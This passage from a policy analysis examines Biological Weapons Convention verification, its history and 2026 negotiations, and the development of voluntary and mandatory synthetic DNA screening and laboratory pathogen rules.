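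Albertson also thinks that the process of making a treaty is valuable in itself. He distinguishes substantive proposals from aspirational and performative ones. Defence officials help shape a substantive proposal, which addresses a security problem that the government expects to face soon. By the time such a treaty is ready to sign, the ministries that must carry it out have argued over its terms and accepted them. A president can announce a moratorium without this process, and a successor can drop it just as easily.

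He complains that governments quickly ignore or break declarations. One of his examples is the joint statement of January 2022 in which the five recognised nuclear powers affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and made nuclear threats. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping repeated the sentence in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

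The obvious objection to Albertson's argument is New START. It was binding, and he himself calls it largely effective, but Russia stopped carrying out its obligations in 2023 and no court or other authority could make it resume. Albertson accepts that Moscow and Beijing bear much of the blame for the present situation. But Russia and China have also rejected American offers of restraint on missile defence, space and cyber weapons, so informal measures have not secured their cooperation either.

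His case is strongest for warheads on missiles, stored weapons and very small nuclear tests, which are hard to count or detect without the other side's cooperation. It is weaker for missile silos and large explosions, which satellites and seismic stations can detect without a treaty. The kind of treaty he proposes would also require Russia to restore the access it withdrew first, while it was still promising to respect the numerical limits.

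## The Biological Weapons Convention and what was built because it has no inspectors

Russia and the United States have lost the inspections they once had, but the parties to the BWC, which entered into force in 1975, never agreed on any. They have relied instead on voluntary reports, export controls, regular meetings and a UN procedure for investigating attacks.

### What the convention bans and what it lacks

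Article 1 of the convention bans every biological agent and toxin unless a state holds it for a peaceful purpose, such as medicine or protection against disease, and in a type and amount that fit the purpose. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion, and the convention uses it instead of a list of forbidden germs. A laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but growing 50 kg of them would break the treaty, because no vaccine test needs that much. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to spread such agents for hostile purposes.

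CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of Richard Guthrie's reports from the convention's meetings in Geneva, notes that this wording keeps the ban up to date because it covers even undiscovered pathogens. But the wording also makes a violation hard to prove, because an inspector who found anthrax bacteria in a freezer would still have to establish what they were for.

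The parties have no organisation that could do this work. Their Implementation Support Unit, in the UN's Geneva offices, arranges meetings and collects paperwork. It began in 2006 with three staff and has had about four in recent years. The budget for the whole convention is roughly $2 million a year. The inspectorate for chemical weapons employs about 500 people.

A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, which may order an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, when it alleged that the United States was supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia had offered little evidence, but any of the five permanent members would veto an investigation of itself even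 if the complaint were well founded.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and violated it from the beginning. In the early 1970s its leaders enlarged their weapons programme and set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, which developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases.

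In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation but had no right to visit, and American scientists disagreed for years about whether the Soviet account was true. Meselson and colleagues disproved it in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) by mapping where the victims had been and finding that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then, President Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

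Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In 1992 Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s before any outsiders had entered Russia's military biological sites. Russian teams had toured plants belonging to the American drug company Pfizer, and those visits seem to have hardened the industry's opposition to inspections.

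Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had in fact ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and his government then destroyed its stocks. Without inspectors, the United States had no good way to prove this, though Soviet leaders might not have believed it even with proof.

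### Whether the ban restrained other states

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) argues that the convention deserves more credit than it usually gets. Biological weapons have not spread the way many commentators feared half a century ago, and Guthrie thinks the treaty is a major reason.

The known exceptions are few. South Africa, a party to the convention, ran a small secret programme in the 1980s that mostly produced poisons for assassinations. Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War. The US State Department has assessed for several years that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both governments deny.

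All these governments concealed or denied what they were doing, and none claimed a right to biological weapons. This suggests that the ban has some effect, since a government that expected no penalty would have little reason to hide its work. But governments hide most weapons research anyway. They may also have had little interest in these weapons, which act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. Nixon gave them up three years before the treaty existed, partly because his advisers thought the United States did not need them.

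The Soviet leadership evidently thought biological weapons had military value, so military uselessness cannot explain every state's restraint. The convention probably made these weapons less attractive to states with only a limited interest in them, but it failed to stop the Soviet Union, which wanted them badly. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because few states have been caught with biological weapons programmes but nobody inspects for them. The low count is therefore much weaker evidence of restraint than the equivalent count for nuclear programmes.

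### How the verification protocol failed in 2001

The discoveries in Russia and Iraq persuaded the parties to start negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995. Under the draft, states would have declared their biodefence programmes, their high-containment laboratories and some of their production plants. A new organisation would have visited a selection of these sites and could have investigated a suspected violation at a party's request.

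Drug companies objected that visitors might learn their manufacturing methods or carry off a valuable strain on a swab. American officials also worried about biodefence, because scientists preparing defences against a weapon often have to study how it works. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. They had also assembled a small production plant in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy, to learn whether outsiders would notice. The government considered both projects defensive and therefore lawful, but a foreign inspector might well have disagreed.

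The third dispute was about trade. Article 10 of the convention promises parties the fullest possible exchange of biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes. Iran and several other developing countries argued that a state that accepted inspections should no longer face special export restrictions. The exporting countries insisted on keeping the right to refuse a sale.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government would not accept the draft, even if it were reworded. He objected that inspections would probably miss a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of honest laboratories. The talks required consensus, so one refusal was enough to end them. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that some delegations wanted to continue without the United States, and could have done so under a different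 rule.

The new administration disliked several multilateral agreements and had already rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change that spring, so its attitude to treaties probably mattered as much as anything specific to biology. Mahley's argument still deserves attention, because he complained that inspections would reveal very little about cheats and a great deal about everyone else, and it is not obvious how both could be true.

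### Why inspections can find too little and reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals seldom agree to stop arming against each other, even though both would save money. They argue that a state will limit its weapons only if it can check that its rival is doing the same, but that the access needed for checking may also show the inspecting state where to attack. They call this a trade-off between transparency and security.

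A simple inequality captures the idea. Let m be the least access that would convince one side that the other is complying, and let M be the most access the other side can grant without endangering itself. A verified agreement is possible only if

m ≤ M

If m is larger, any inspection strict enough to reassure one government is too intrusive for the other, and both keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the great-power rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq feared that inspectors would expose its weakness to Iran and help the United States choose targets. Some of this fear was justified, because American intelligence used the UN inspections to spy on Iraq's security services, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in December 1998.

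*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why the problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in civilian industry and in a state's other military work. If military use is hard to distinguish, inspectors need more access, so m rises. If the technology is highly integrated, each visit exposes more secrets unrelated to the violation, so M falls.

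According to Daley, Vaynman and Volpe contrast missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, immobile and has little civilian use, so silos can be counted by satellite without anyone entering the base. A fermenter, the steel tank in which microbes grow, can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon, and its building may also house many commercial processes unrelated to weapons.

Suppose inspectors visit a vaccine factory. From the outside, its fermenter looks much the same whatever is growing in it, so they ask for production records and take a sample. The records reveal how the company makes its product, and the sample's genetic sequence may reveal a strain that took years to develop. If the sample is harmless, the inspectors know only what was in the fermenter that day, because workers can empty and sterilise it within hours. So they need to ask for more records or return without warning.

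Inspectors also cannot use the kind of accounting that works for uranium. Bacteria that divide every half hour double 20 times in ten hours, multiplying about a millionfold. With enough nutrients, a milligram could therefore grow to about a kilogram overnight. Inspectors could not reliably detect a missing milligram by taking stock. Mahley's two complaints were compatible, because inspectors could learn a good deal about a company's business and still not know whether it had ever made a weapon.

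### What would count against this explanation

The theory does not easily explain the 2001 negotiations. Britain, Germany and Switzerland all had large drug industries but were prepared to accept inspections that the United States rejected. Several governments had run practice visits at drug and biotechnology plants during the 1990s, and British officials concluded from theirs that companies could protect their secrets by covering equipment and limiting what visitors sampled. Fermenters work the same way in all these countries, so technology cannot explain why their governments disagreed. Military secrets might, because the United States had by far the largest biodefence programme to protect.

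Chemical weapons are another difficulty for Vaynman and Volpe's theory. Chemistry is as deeply embedded in civilian industry as biology is, yet nearly every state has accepted inspections of its commercial chemical plants since 1997. The theory's supporters can reply that a chemical attack on a military scale needs tonnes of material, often made from a few recognisable ingredients, so violations are easier to distinguish. That seems right, but someone who already knows which treaties succeeded may be tempted to classify the technologies they cover as distinguishable. A fair test of the theory would have to classify technologies before considering whether their treaties succeeded.

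UN inspectors in Iraq uncovered a biological weapons programme. Iraq had presented its main production site, al-Hakam, as an animal feed plant. The inspectors became suspicious when they found that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the growth medium in which microbes multiply, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk for an offensive programme. It denied having put them into weapons until August, when Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected. The case shows that inspections can work in biology, but Iraq had accepted them only after losing a war, and it took four years of inspections to obtain these admissions.

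The theory would be in serious doubt if rivals with large biotechnology industries accepted routine inspections without any change in the technology. It would also be weakened if governments refused to use a new test that could reveal a laboratory's purpose without exposing its secrets. For now, it explains well why a verification agreement in biology is hard to reach. It explains less about the failure in 2001, which Daley attributes partly to ordinary politics.

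### Annual returns

Since 1987 the parties have exchanged information every year under confidence-building measures, which they expanded in 1991. Each government is supposed to report by 15 April on its high-containment laboratories, biodefence work, vaccine plants, relevant laws, unusual outbreaks of disease and any past weapons programme. The reports give other governments a picture of what is normal in a country and a basis for asking questions when something changes.

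The convention's confidence-building measures are a political commitment, so a government that submits no annual return suffers no penalty. For decades, fewer than half the parties took part in a typical year, and participation reached about half only in the early 2020s. Many governments also restrict their returns to other parties, so outside researchers cannot examine them.

Nobody checks the returns that do arrive. The Soviet Union submitted returns from the start but left out its weapons programme. Russia acknowledged that programme in its return for 1992, after Yeltsin had admitted it in public. Returns therefore work best between governments with little to hide, where they can prevent a misunderstanding about a new laboratory.

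### The Secretary-General's investigators

Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack. The General Assembly gave him this power in 1987, and he does not need the Security Council's approval, so no permanent member can veto an inquiry. He has no standing inspectorate, so he assembles a team when he needs one from a roster of experts and laboratories that governments nominate.

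The best-known investigation took place in Syria in 2013. The team confirmed that someone had used the nerve agent sarin near Damascus that August, but its mandate did not allow it to say who. The mechanism has never been used to investigate a biological attack. Investigating one would be harder because the team would have to work out whether the outbreak was natural before asking who had caused it, and by then patients might have recovered and samples decayed.

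An accused state can refuse to let the team in. The mechanism also covers only alleged use, so it would not help a government that suspected a secret stockpile. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked the Secretary-General to review the rules, which have not changed since the General Assembly approved them in 1990, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The rules predate most modern genetic analysis, but Western governments resisted earlier Russian proposals of this kind because they suspected that reopening the rules would weaken the mechanism's independence.

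### The Australia Group

The Australia Group, which controls exports, first met in 1985, after UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Some of those weapons were made from ingredients bought legally from Western firms. The group's members added biological goods in the early 1990s. In the 1980s, an American culture collection had shipped anthrax strains to Iraq with government approval.

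The group's main products are common control lists covering dangerous pathogens and toxins, and equipment such as fermenters that hold 20 litres or more. Members apply the lists through national licensing and notices of refusal, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do with theirs.

The Australia Group's lists do not legally bind member governments, and states outside the group can ignore them. Russia and China are not members, although China's export list resembles the group's. India joined in 2018, which weakened the claim that the group was just a club of rich countries. Resolution 1540 obliges every state to have some kind of export control, but it does not require states to use the group's lists.

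The effect of these export controls is hard to measure. As with nuclear goods, controls on equipment can delay or expose a programme that has to import it. They are less effective against the spread of pathogens, many of which occur in nature, and of fermenters, which more and more countries make themselves. The political damage is clearer, because the dispute over Article 10 that divided negotiators in 2001 has continued in every forum since.

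### Meetings between review conferences

After the protocol failed, the parties agreed to meet every year between their five-yearly review conferences. At these meetings, which began in 2003, officials met scientists, doctors and police, and could compare laws and laboratory practices. The parties could seldom decide anything there, and none had to act on what it heard.

Annual meetings since 2022 have dealt only with procedure because Russia objects to how observers may take part, according to CBW Events. In December 2025 the parties met for a single day and could not agree on an agenda. The consensus rule lets any government that dislikes the work stop the whole meeting, while a government that ignores the annual returns withholds only its own information.

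### The American proposal for AI verification

The United States had shown little interest in verification for more than two decades when President Trump raised it at the UN on 23 September 2025. He promised an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust."

Many specialists welcomed the attention. NTI called it timely, and Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the parties to worry less about the details and use the political opening. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, told a General Assembly committee that there was a chance to modernise the convention, but also a responsibility to do so in a way that built confidence between states.

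The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a veteran observer of the convention's meetings, reports that the White House never published a plan and that American diplomats submitted no paper when the convention's working group met in December 2025. Instead, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who had also opposed extending New START, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics.

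DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual returns, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These are sensible uses, but they mostly help a government that wants to comply. He mentioned verification only at the end and did not connect it with AI. According to The Trench, the American speakers sidestepped a question about how to establish that an AI system was reliable enough for the job.

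A serious version of the idea would have to deal with the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Software that compared a country's purchases, publications and laboratory records might detect a pattern that human inspectors would miss, making weapons work easier to distinguish from peaceful work. But it could also infer trade secrets from the same records. Daley makes this argument about monitoring the training of AI models, and it seems to apply equally to vaccine plants. The proposal had produced no visible negotiation by the time the working group met in August 2026. The only paper submitted before that session was from Iran and concerned banning attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

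### The working group and the 2027 Review Conference

The parties created the working group at their Ninth Review Conference in 2022 and gave it 60 days of substantive meetings over four years, of which it has used 55. Its draft report covers verification, annual returns, scientific advice, aid to developing countries and several other subjects. The report needs every party's consent.

By the end of the August session, the parties had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, up from 75% in February, according to CBW Events. But under the group's rules, each agreed paragraph is provisional until the whole report is adopted, and the unagreed text includes disputes that go back decades.

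The most concrete results would be two new bodies. One would advise the parties on science, with a committee of up to 25 experts, and the other would match requests for technical help with donors. The parties have also agreed to enlarge the support unit but have left the number of new staff blank. In August the United States objected to letting donors that are not parties to the convention, such as the European Union, pay into the fund for technical help. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not.

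The draft would have the Tenth Review Conference set up another group to discuss compliance and verification, but it would not create inspectors. CBW Events says the idea of another group has clear support from all sides. The parties still disagree about what the group should discuss. The United States wanted it to cover only Articles 1 and 2, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Other governments wanted it to cover more of the treaty, some so that they could raise refused exports under Article 10. In August a Dutch diplomat found wording that settled most of this, but the United States still had questions about whether any measures could be legally binding.

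The hardest subject is still export licences. Importing countries want a way to challenge a refusal, and exporting countries want to keep the final say. The chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, also set aside the question of whether the new bodies should decide by consensus. Supporters of that rule consider it the basis of multilateral diplomacy, while critics point out that it lets one government block everyone else, as happened in 2001. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the delegations that had objected to the general direction in recent sessions, but its account of August shows the United States often withholding agreement as well.

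The Working Group's final session is due on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The parties' annual meeting the following week is supposed to set dates for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) records that the parties could adopt the group's recommendations sooner at a special conference. Little time remains for one. The chairman wants the Tenth Review Conference to be able to put some decisions into effect at once, because the next is not due until 2032.

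Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could implode without agreement. CBW Events reports that some delegates have begun to ask privately whether a different forum would be better, and Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice. Moving the work there, an example of regime shifting, would avoid the quarrel over exports because the Geneva Protocol contains no promise of technical cooperation. But the protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so investigators under it could examine a suspected attack but not a secret factory.

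## National and industry rules for laboratories and synthetic DNA

No treaty regulates the sale of synthetic DNA. The BWC forbids making a weapon with it, but sets no rules for the companies that make genes to order and ship them to laboratories. Biologists use these genes to develop vaccines, drugs and crops. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook in New York made infectious poliovirus without a natural sample, showing that the same trade could also help someone make a dangerous virus. Some companies were already screening orders by then or began soon afterwards, well before any government asked them to. Governments followed with guidance, and the United States later attached conditions to research funding. Together, these measures are the nearest precedent in the nuclear and biological fields for governing a commercial technology that has no treaty of its own.

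### What happens to an order

Suppose a university virologist orders a gene from a member of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA makers founded in 2009. The company first takes her name, institution, address and telephone number, and checks the name against government lists of people it may not supply. Software then compares the sequence she ordered with databases of regulated pathogens and toxins.

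If the software finds a match, a human expert reviews it. The consortium's protocol allows the company to accept the order, accept it after further checks on the customer, or reject it (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). A match does not prove bad intent, since vaccine developers need genes from dangerous viruses. The company therefore asks the virologist what the gene is for and confirms independently that she works where she says she does. If it still has doubts, it refuses the order, and American guidance advises it to contact the FBI. It keeps its records for eight years, the time US prosecutors have to charge someone with possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose.

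The reviewer has to judge the purpose of an order, as an inspector under the BWC would, but has the advantage that nothing has been made yet and the customer must answer questions to get the gene. Confidentiality is still a problem, because an order can reveal what a drug company is working on. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019, addresses this by encrypting both the orders and the database before comparing them. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, this lets a customer accept a check that would otherwise expose too much.

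### How the companies agreed on a standard

DNA makers organised partly to protect themselves. In 2004 the US Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the vaccine strain too, and companies feared that they might commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order. Seven of them formed a first consortium in 2006, partly to press for better-designed rules. The consortium agreed with the FBI on how to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

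In 2009 the industry nearly split over the cost of screening orders. A mainly German association was finishing a code of conduct under which experts would review doubtful orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, announced a fully automatic alternative that was faster and cheaper but less thorough. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics objected that many companies already screened more thoroughly, and the two firms withdrew the plan within months. That November they joined three others in founding the present consortium, whose protocol requires human review.

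The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its own guidance in October 2010. An advisory board had recommended in 2006 that the government set compulsory standards and make research funding depend on compliance. Officials chose voluntary guidance because they could update it more easily than a law and would not need to set up a regulator. The guidance focused on pathogens and toxins that other laws already controlled, and some in the industry thought it less demanding than their existing practice. A 2015 study from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, found that companies widely followed it.

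### The cost of screening when a rival does not

Gammack, an executive at a company that screens DNA orders, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the checks are costly, delay some orders and occasionally force the company to turn away business, while a competitor that skips them may win the sale. He calls the consortium's arrangement "largely an honor system".

An example with invented figures shows when a company would screen of its own accord. Suppose it fills 1,000 orders a year and makes $10 on each before paying for screening, which costs $4 an order. If it screens, it earns $6,000. If it doesn't, it saves $4,000 but loses the customers who buy only from companies that screen. Let f be the share of its orders that come from those customers. Screening pays if

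6,000 ≥ 10,000 × (1 − f)

which means that f must be at least 0.4. More generally, f must be at least c / m, where c is the cost of screening an order and m is the profit on an order before that cost.

| Profit per order before screening | Share of orders that must depend on screening |
|---|---|
| $20 | 20% |
| $10 | 40% |
| $5 | 80% |

A voluntary standard is therefore harder to keep as prices and profits fall. Epstein and colleagues describe this pressure around 2009, when DNA was getting cheaper but experts' time was not. Free software lowers the screening cost, c, but someone must still review the matches. The example also favors the firm that screens, because it assumes that none of the firm's other customers leave for a cheaper rival.

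A legal penalty changes the calculation, but perhaps less than legislators expect. Suppose none of the company's customers care about screening, it charges $100 an order, and the law allows a fine of 5% of revenue. The largest possible fine is then $5,000 a year, while screening costs $4,000. A company that cared only about money would comply only if it thought its chance of paying that fine was at least 80% each year. Regular audits matter as much as the size of the fine, unless the regulator can also stop the company from selling.

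In 2009, GeneArt and DNA2.0 gave up a cheaper method even though no law or funder required it. Cost alone would not have predicted this decision. Both were prominent companies with more reputation to lose than a small, little-known firm, and the industry hoped that good conduct would keep legislators from writing another law like the one on smallpox.

### From guidance to a condition of federal money

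HHS updated its guidance in 2023 but kept it voluntary. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). (Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA.) From 26 April 2025, researchers with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order also called for proposals within 180 days for legislation covering laboratories without federal funding, according to ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025).

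The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes stricter rules for the same buyers. They may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whereas the old framework relied on their own assurances. They must also check customers and report orders that raise concern. A benchtop machine must not run any job that verified software has not authorised.

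A buyer who breaks the rule can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. This penalty is far heavier than the fine in the example, but it applies to the buyer, so a supplier with no federally funded customers can ignore it.

The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so most of it is not yet in force. Wang (2026) reports in *The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA* that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

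Nobody knows exactly how much of the market the funding condition covers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded bodies make up about three-quarters of American customers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of American research on human pathogens is not federally funded. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, cite an estimate that the government funds 75% of the country's life-science research. These estimates measure three different things, and the repeated three-quarters figure may come from a single rough guess. Mehta and Hopkins also list drug companies among the main purchasers, and those companies pay for most of their own research.

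By one estimate, American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. If three-quarters of that spending were federally funded, the new policy would directly cover 23–30% of the world market. Its indirect reach could be larger, because a foreign company that wants to sell to American universities has to screen too, and may find it simpler to screen everyone.

### Which rules apply in November 2026

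| Measure | Whom it covers | Compulsory? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium protocol | Member companies | No | In use |
| HHS guidance of 2010, revised 2023 | DNA suppliers and users | No | Published advice |
| US framework of 2024 | Federally funded buyers | As a condition of funding | Replaced |
| US policy of November 2026 | Federally funded buyers | As a condition of funding | Issued; fully in force from October 2027 |
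| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Suppliers, whoever funds the buyer | Would be | Before Congress |
| UK guidance of 2024 | Suppliers and users | No | Published advice |
| EU Biotech Act | All who make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Would be | Proposal; adoption expected in 2027 |

The European Commission's proposal of December 2025 is the most demanding item in the table. It would have member states audit suppliers according to risk and fine those that fail to comply up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. A New Zealand bill would also make screening compulsory, but it has stalled in a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. Mehta and Hopkins report that China and India have no national screening policy. Two large Chinese manufacturers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the consortium and attest that they screen.

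As of late 2026, none of these screening schemes binds every supplier in a major market. Gammack notes that California is considering its own law, but he thinks separate state rules would be hard to administer.

### Dangerous pathogens in laboratories

American law is much stricter about the pathogens themselves. In 1995 an Ohio man with links to a white supremacist group bought plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Congress responded with controls on shipping such agents. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, Congress extended the controls to possession and use.

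The US select agent programme requires any laboratory that wants to hold a listed pathogen or toxin to register with the federal government, whether or not it takes public money. The FBI checks each person who will have access, and inspectors visit the site. Possession without registration is a crime. The list includes some viral genomes and toxin genes, so American law already restricts a small part of what DNA companies could make.

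Registration is better at keeping outsiders away from these agents than at controlling insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters were sent by an army laboratory scientist who was authorised to work with the bacteria. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found the genetic evidence less conclusive than the government had claimed. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an army site in Utah had been sending out live anthrax samples for about a decade because its staff believed they were dead. Inspections of the site, which was registered, had not caught the error.

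Separate policies cover risky experiments. Since 1976, institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have had to follow its guidelines on genetic engineering, under which local committees review proposed work. Later policies added scrutiny of research that others could misuse or that might make a pathogen more dangerous. The latest of these was due to take effect in May 2025, but a day earlier Trump's order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it. A new policy appeared in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, as saying some categories of research are too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for reporting on high-risk work.

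Several other countries control pathogens by law. British laboratories must tell the Home Office which listed agents they hold. Canada licenses laboratories that work with human pathogens and requires security clearance for work with the most sensitive pathogens. Australia keeps a register of comparable agents. Resolution 1540 obliges every state to have some measures of this kind. Oversight of experiments is much rarer. The 2021 Global Health Security Index, which NTI helped to produce, found that 94% of countries had no national oversight of research with potential for misuse.

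### How far screening spread, and why governments want mandates

According to Mehta and Hopkins, by 2024 the major suppliers of synthetic DNA commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that independent checks have found weaknesses in screening, and that in one case suppliers of screening software issued corrections before the findings were published.

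*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security. The goals include getting most companies to screen and to pass realistic tests, while keeping public disclosures from revealing to criminals which companies are weak. Governments that audit suppliers will therefore have to keep some results secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the audits work.

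Voluntary screening achieved a lot for a standard without legal force. A few competing firms wrote the standard, and it spread to companies in a rival country whose government had no policy on screening. It spread most easily among large firms, as one would expect from the cost example.

Mehta and Hopkins attribute the shift towards mandates to several developments at about the same time. Scientists had made more viruses from synthetic DNA, including horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in work published in 2018. The coronavirus pandemic drew politicians' attention to biology, and officials began to worry that AI would help people design dangerous agents. Workable screening methods already existed, and the industry was asking for rules. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 since 2022. But most of the 18 were reports, letters and bills, and only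 the 2024 framework set a screening requirement that anyone had to meet.

Companies that already screen have a commercial interest in the mandate they are requesting, because it would impose the same cost on their competitors. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* recommends a mandate partly on those grounds. This interest does not make the request insincere, since these firms took on the cost voluntarily. But legislators have reason to check that the rules don't favour large companies, which can spread the expense over more orders. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA makers and scientists in calling for compulsory screening, in an open letter that FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes. Compulsory screening would cost the AI companies little,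 because the duty would fall on DNA suppliers.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University supports screening but regards it as one tool among many. According to Wang, she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural epidemic. She had earlier praised the voluntary 2010 guidance as cheap and adaptable, and argued against stricter oversight. Her caution is useful because a mandate for DNA suppliers would not stop people from obtaining or altering pathogens in other ways.

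### Eighteen months between American rules

Between May 2025 and November 2026, specialists disagreed about whether the United States still had a rule. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats the 2024 framework as in force until officials revised it, while Epstein and colleagues describe it as countermanded. The framework had scheduled a stricter second stage for 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the guidance that suppliers needed to comply had still not appeared. The government replaced the whole framework three weeks after the deadline.

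The large companies had been screening for years without the framework and had no obvious reason to stop. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether smaller companies stopped, so the damage is hard to measure. The clearest loss was pressure from buyers. In the cost example, the framework raised f, the share of orders that depended on screening, for any company selling to American universities. Once universities could no longer tell whether the government would enforce the condition, f probably fell back towards the share of orders from customers who cared about screening anyway. A small firm deciding whether to buy screening software and hire a reviewer therefore had good reason to wait.

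The change in American policy also left other countries with less to follow. Britain's guidance resembles the American guidance of 2023, and foreign suppliers had been preparing to meet an American condition of sale. An international agreement would not have stopped the United States from changing its mind, as its withdrawals from arms control treaties show, but other governments would still have had a common standard to apply in the meantime.

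The new policy faces the same risk, because a later president can revise or revoke it. An act of Congress would be harder to undo. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026, which would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen all orders and customers. The House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. NTI is already asking the sponsors to combine them into one bill for the next Congress.

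## When overlapping institutions support or undercut one another

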